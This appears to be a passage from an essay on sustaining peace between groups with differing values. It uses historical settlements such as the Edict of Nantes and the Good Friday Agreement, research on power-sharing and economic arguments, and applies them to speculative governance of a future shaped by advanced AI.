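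These arrangements lasted until the Empire ended in 1806. Few of their negotiators believed in religious freedom as a principle, so the case supports Gray more than Rawls. But a rough balance of power also helped keep the rules in place, as did France and Sweden, which guaranteed the treaty.

France had a much weaker minority, with Protestants making up less than a tenth of the population. Henry IV, who had given up Protestantism to secure the throne, issued the Edict of Nantes in April 1598 after 36 years of recurring civil war. The edict let Protestants worship in certain places, hold public office and take cases to courts with judges of both faiths. Henry also let them keep garrisons in dozens of fortified towns, in case a later king went back on the terms.

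Louis XIII captured the most important of these towns, La Rochelle, in 1628. The next year he took away the Protestants' military rights but left their religious ones. They lived under the edict for another 56 years with no means to defend it. Louis XIV then closed their churches, lodged soldiers in their homes until they converted, and in October 1685 revoked the edict, which Henry had declared perpetual. About 200,000 Protestants fled, including many skilled craftsmen and merchants. Louis XIV gave up the gains from living together in order to have a kingdom with one religion.

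### Northern Ireland

In Northern Ireland, unionists want to remain in the United Kingdom and nationalists want a united Ireland. About 3,500 people died in three decades of violence over this question. By the 1990s, neither the British army nor the Irish Republican Army (IRA) expected to win outright. The British and Irish governments and most local parties reached the Good Friday Agreement on 10 April 1998, and 71 percent of Northern Ireland's voters approved it.

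The Good Friday Agreement leaves Northern Ireland in the United Kingdom unless a majority votes to leave, so both sides can keep their aims and pursue them peacefully. Unionists and nationalists govern together. The First Minister and deputy First Minister have equal powers, and neither can hold office without the other. This protects each community, but it also lets the largest party on either side bring down the government.

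| No full government | Immediate cause |
|---|---|
| February to May 2000 | A dispute over IRA disarmament |
| October 2002 to May 2007 | Allegations of an IRA spy ring at the Assembly |
| January 2017 to January 2020 | Sinn Féin, the largest nationalist party, withdrew after a scandal over energy subsidies |
| February 2022 to February 2024 | The Democratic Unionist Party (DUP) withdrew over trade rules after Brexit |

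These gaps add up to about ten of the 27 years since power-sharing began, yet none led back to large-scale violence. The balance between the two communities also shifted. Unionists had dominated Northern Ireland since its creation in 1921, but Sinn Féin became the largest party in 2022, and its leader in the Assembly, Michelle O'Neill, became First Minister in 2024. Unionists accepted this without returning to war. This only partly answers Rawls, because neither community became strong enough to do without the other, and two governments backed the agreement.

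The parties still seem to value power-sharing despite their poor relations. The Irish Times' *Stormont staggers on, but this is a dangerous moment for Northern Ireland* (2026) described bitter exchanges in the Assembly in September but found little desire to end power-sharing. The Irish Times' *Northern Secretary ‘does not detect’ conditions for a united Ireland poll* (2026) reported that in November Britain's Northern Ireland Secretary warned of an "impending crisis" if the parties did not set a budget. The Institute for Government's *Northern Ireland’s “government in name only” is failing to deliver* adds that the dominant parties don't seem to face consequences for poor results.

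4ni's *SDLP Unveils Three-Phase Plan To End Stormont Stalemate* (2026) describes one proposed reform. If a party refused to nominate a First Minister or deputy First Minister, the right to do so would pass to the next eligible party. This would make government more reliable but weaken the guarantee that neither community's largest party can be left out.

### How long does power-sharing last?

*Power-sharing, conflict resolution, and the logic of pre-emptive defection* (Johnson, 2020) examines 168 pairs of governments and rebel groups that signed settlements between 1975 and 2015. The conflict ended in 43 percent of the pairs, meaning that the fighting stopped within six months and did not resume for at least five years. The study excludes Northern Ireland because the parties that signed its agreement were only loosely tied to armed groups.

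The results depended heavily on whether power-sharing would continue after the first elections. The table gives Johnson's estimates for an otherwise average conflict.

| Political power-sharing in the settlement | Chance that the conflict ends |
|---|---|
| None | 58% |
| A coalition that lasts only until elections | 22% |
| A permanent guarantee in the constitution | 94% |

Johnson's explanation is that rebels know governments usually have the advantage in elections. If the rebels disarm and then lose, they have nothing left to bargain with, so they may go back to war while they still can. In Angola, the rebel leader Jonas Savimbi went back to war after the first round of the 1992 election went badly for him. A permanent guarantee makes losing less dangerous, as in the third row of the earlier table. For example, Burundi gave its Tutsi minority more seats than its share of the population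 and required a two-thirds majority for important laws.

Johnson also lists 16 African settlements signed between 1990 and 2005. The conflict ended after all eight that made constitutional changes, and after none of the eight that set up only a temporary coalition. Some of these successes had other causes. Angola's 2002 settlement came weeks after government troops killed Savimbi, so its success owed at least as much to a military defeat as to constitutional changes. Five years is also a short test, and both Augsburg and Nantes would pass it.

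Sharing control of the army seems to help too. Johnson found that conflicts were more likely to end when rebel leaders got posts in the high command or defence ministry, but merging the ordinary soldiers into one army had no clear effect. In *Civil War Settlements and the Implementation of Military Power-Sharing Arrangements*, Hoddie and Hartzell (2003) studied 16 agreements and found better prospects for peace when the parties fully carried out their military promises. Two AI-empowered groups that merged their data centres might likewise care more about who could give the AI systems orders than about whose engineers worked there.

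Other research is less encouraging. Hartzell and Hoddie (2007) argued in *Crafting Peace* that the more kinds of power-sharing a settlement includes, the longer peace lasts. Fontana, Kartsonaki and colleagues (2020), in *The dataset of political agreements in internal conflicts (PAIC)*, tested this on a larger collection of agreements and found no statistically significant effect. They did find that peace lasted longer when the agreement reserved seats for the relevant groups on public commissions. These commissions often start work early, and leaders can leave unpopular decisions to them. But the researchers tested nine kinds of power-sharing, so the chance that at least one would look significant by luck was more than one in three.

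Studies of this kind must also account for timing, because countries sign these agreements when things are going badly. Economic Policy's *Power-sharing agreements* summarises research by Hannes Mueller and Christopher Rauh, who found that violence followed most agreements within a year. They then compared each country with others that faced a similar risk of conflict but signed no agreement. On this comparison, an agreement reduced the likelihood of violence by 20 percentage points and battle deaths by 60 percent.

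### Can trade supply its own rules?

Constitutional guarantees settle what each side is entitled to before bargaining begins, and moral trade needs something similar. Victoria pays Paul to give up meat only because both accept that his diet is his own business and her money belongs to her. If either could take what they wanted by force, they would not need to trade. Critics can therefore say that basing peace on trade is circular, because trade already depends on settled ownership and a ban on violence.

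Groups can bargain over ownership itself, but the result then depends on their strength when they sign and may not outlast it.

Easier bargaining doesn't remove the problem. Drawing on the economist Ronald Coase, Goldstein and Salib expect AI to make deals so much easier that groups will often reach an efficient result whoever owns what at the start. The main question is then who starts with what. In moral trade, the starting point can also change the result. Suppose Alice would gain $30 million a year from factory farms. Bob can afford only $20 million to prevent them, but he would not accept even $100 million to allow them. They won't trade under either rule, so Alice will farm if the law lets her and won't if it gives Bob a veto.

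However, groups can begin to trade while agreeing on very little. After a ceasefire, neither side may think the other deserves its land, but both may prefer the current line to more fighting. They can then trade across it, and each new deal gives them more to lose from renewed fighting. The rules and the trade can develop together, so the circularity is less of a problem than it seems.

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued in *The Concept of Law* (1961) that any society whose members want to survive needs some rules against violence and some protection for property and promises, whatever else its members believe. He based this partly on people being vulnerable and roughly equal in strength. Even the strongest person has to sleep, so everyone benefits from mutual restraint. However, AI systems don't sleep, and a group with a decisive lead may have nothing to fear from its neighbours.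 Self-interest can therefore support a few basic rules among groups that can seriously hurt one another, but if one group is far stronger than the rest, the rules depend on what that group believes is right.

Even groups that accept the same rules may disagree about whom those rules protect. A ban on violence protects a digital mind from its owner if the mind is a person, but if it is property, a ban on theft protects the owner from anyone who tries to free it. An agreement that ignored this disagreement could be a rotten compromise.

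### Protecting what a minority values most

A peace based on moral trade needs a ban on attack, agreement on what each group can claim at the start, a way to settle disputes over those claims, and limits on threats. Even with these rules, a majority could vote to ban what a minority cares about most.

Suppose 90 people would each pay $1 to ban a ritual, and the ten people who practise it would each pay $100 to keep it. A simple vote would ban the ritual by 90 to 10. The minority could instead pay each of the others $2 to vote against the ban, which would cost each member of the minority $18 and leave everyone better off than under the ban. But the majority could propose the same ban every year, and people who had never minded the ritual could pretend to object to get paid too. A permanent right to hold the ritual would remove the incentive to do either.

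Goldstein and Salib describe two ways to protect minorities from majorities. A country can change how votes count, as the United States does by giving every state two senators, or it can put some matters beyond the reach of ordinary laws, as the Bill of Rights does. The Peace of Westphalia and the Good Friday Agreement also gave each community a veto over some decisions.

A veto protects people who want to stop a new law but can hurt people who need one. In Northern Ireland, 30 of the 90 Assembly members can sign a "petition of concern", after which a bill needs substantial support from both unionists and nationalists. Slugger O'Toole's *Weekly Bulletin 14/11/26* (2026) reports that the DUP used one against a Sinn Féin bill on Irish-language education. Many nationalists care deeply about the language, and a rule meant to protect each community's identity could prevent them from getting more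 support for it. A right to run Irish-language schools would be harder for unionists to block.

AI could also create new majorities. Producing a human voter takes many years, and parents have little control over how their children vote. Goldstein and Salib point out that if every AI system had a vote, whoever could afford the most computing power could create the most voters. They suggest denying votes to systems that only do what their owners want, since their owners already vote. Systems with their own preferences could share a limited fraction of all votes, or the law could limit how fast they reproduce. Many of these rules would have to be in the constitution, because otherwise an early majority of AI voters could repeal them.

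Groups have some reason to accept such limits before they know who will be in the majority. They have more reason if they are still reflecting on their values, because a group now in the majority may later adopt a view that almost nobody shares. But a group that expects to remain dominant has less reason to agree. Many groups would also accept a right to use one's own resources for temples or music, but not for torturing digital minds.

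### Markets and democracy in the far future

Goldstein and Salib believe that markets and democracy could govern even a civilisation spread across much of the reachable universe. They imagine many levels of government, with wider federations having weaker rules. A remote planet would mostly run itself, and the widest federation might have only the basic rules that peaceful dealings require.

To test this, they take the usual arguments for markets and democracy and ask whether each would survive advanced AI and the settlement of space. They think most would, and one of their arguments about markets gives groups with linear values more reason to keep the peace. Even after such groups have divided everything, they can gain from specialising. One could study spacecraft propulsion while the other studied how to turn matter into computers. Every year of delay puts more of the universe permanently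 out of reach, so faster progress would leave more for both. The paperclip and staple makers would then have more to lose from a war, at least until they ran out of useful things to discover.

They also see little problem with letting whoever reaches resources in space first keep them, because trade can later move the resources to people who value them more. For example, John D. Rockefeller's Standard Oil once dominated the American oil industry but does not dominate world markets today. That is partly because the government was strong enough to break the company up, and two great powers dividing the galaxies might have no such government above them.

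Goldstein and Salib expect the argument that democracy pools voters' knowledge to become weaker, since pooling will matter less if technology lets individuals make very accurate predictions. The argument that democracy helps to correct mistakes could become stronger, because the future will be harder to foresee and a bad ruler who lives for a very long time could stay in power unless voters can remove him.

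In a model by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, a rich elite facing a revolution offers to share its wealth, but the poor don't believe the offer because the elite can withdraw it once the danger has passed. Giving the poor the vote makes the offer believable, since they can then set taxes themselves. Democracy can therefore solve a problem like Fearon's within a country by giving lasting power to the side that is about to become weaker.

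Elections also affect how rulers spend money. Suppose a ruler has $100 to spend in a country of 100 people. If he needs only five supporters to stay in office, he can give each of them $20. If he needs 51, he can give each of them less than $2, so he would do better to spend the money on a public good worth $3 to everyone. Goldstein and Salib see no obvious reason why this would change in the far future.

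But a ruler with loyal AI soldiers and officials might need so few supporters that he could cancel elections. Goldstein and Salib reply that new technology might also give ordinary citizens powerful weapons, and that AI systems with their own goals might demand a share of the wealth. Either would make for an uneasy peace, and a ruler would have good reason to choose AI systems whose only goal was to obey.

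They also argue that a state funded by taxes on privately owned AI would still depend on its citizens, who could refuse to pay or shut down production. That gives citizens some power as long as they own the systems. A government that owned a single dominant AI could fund and defend itself without its citizens.
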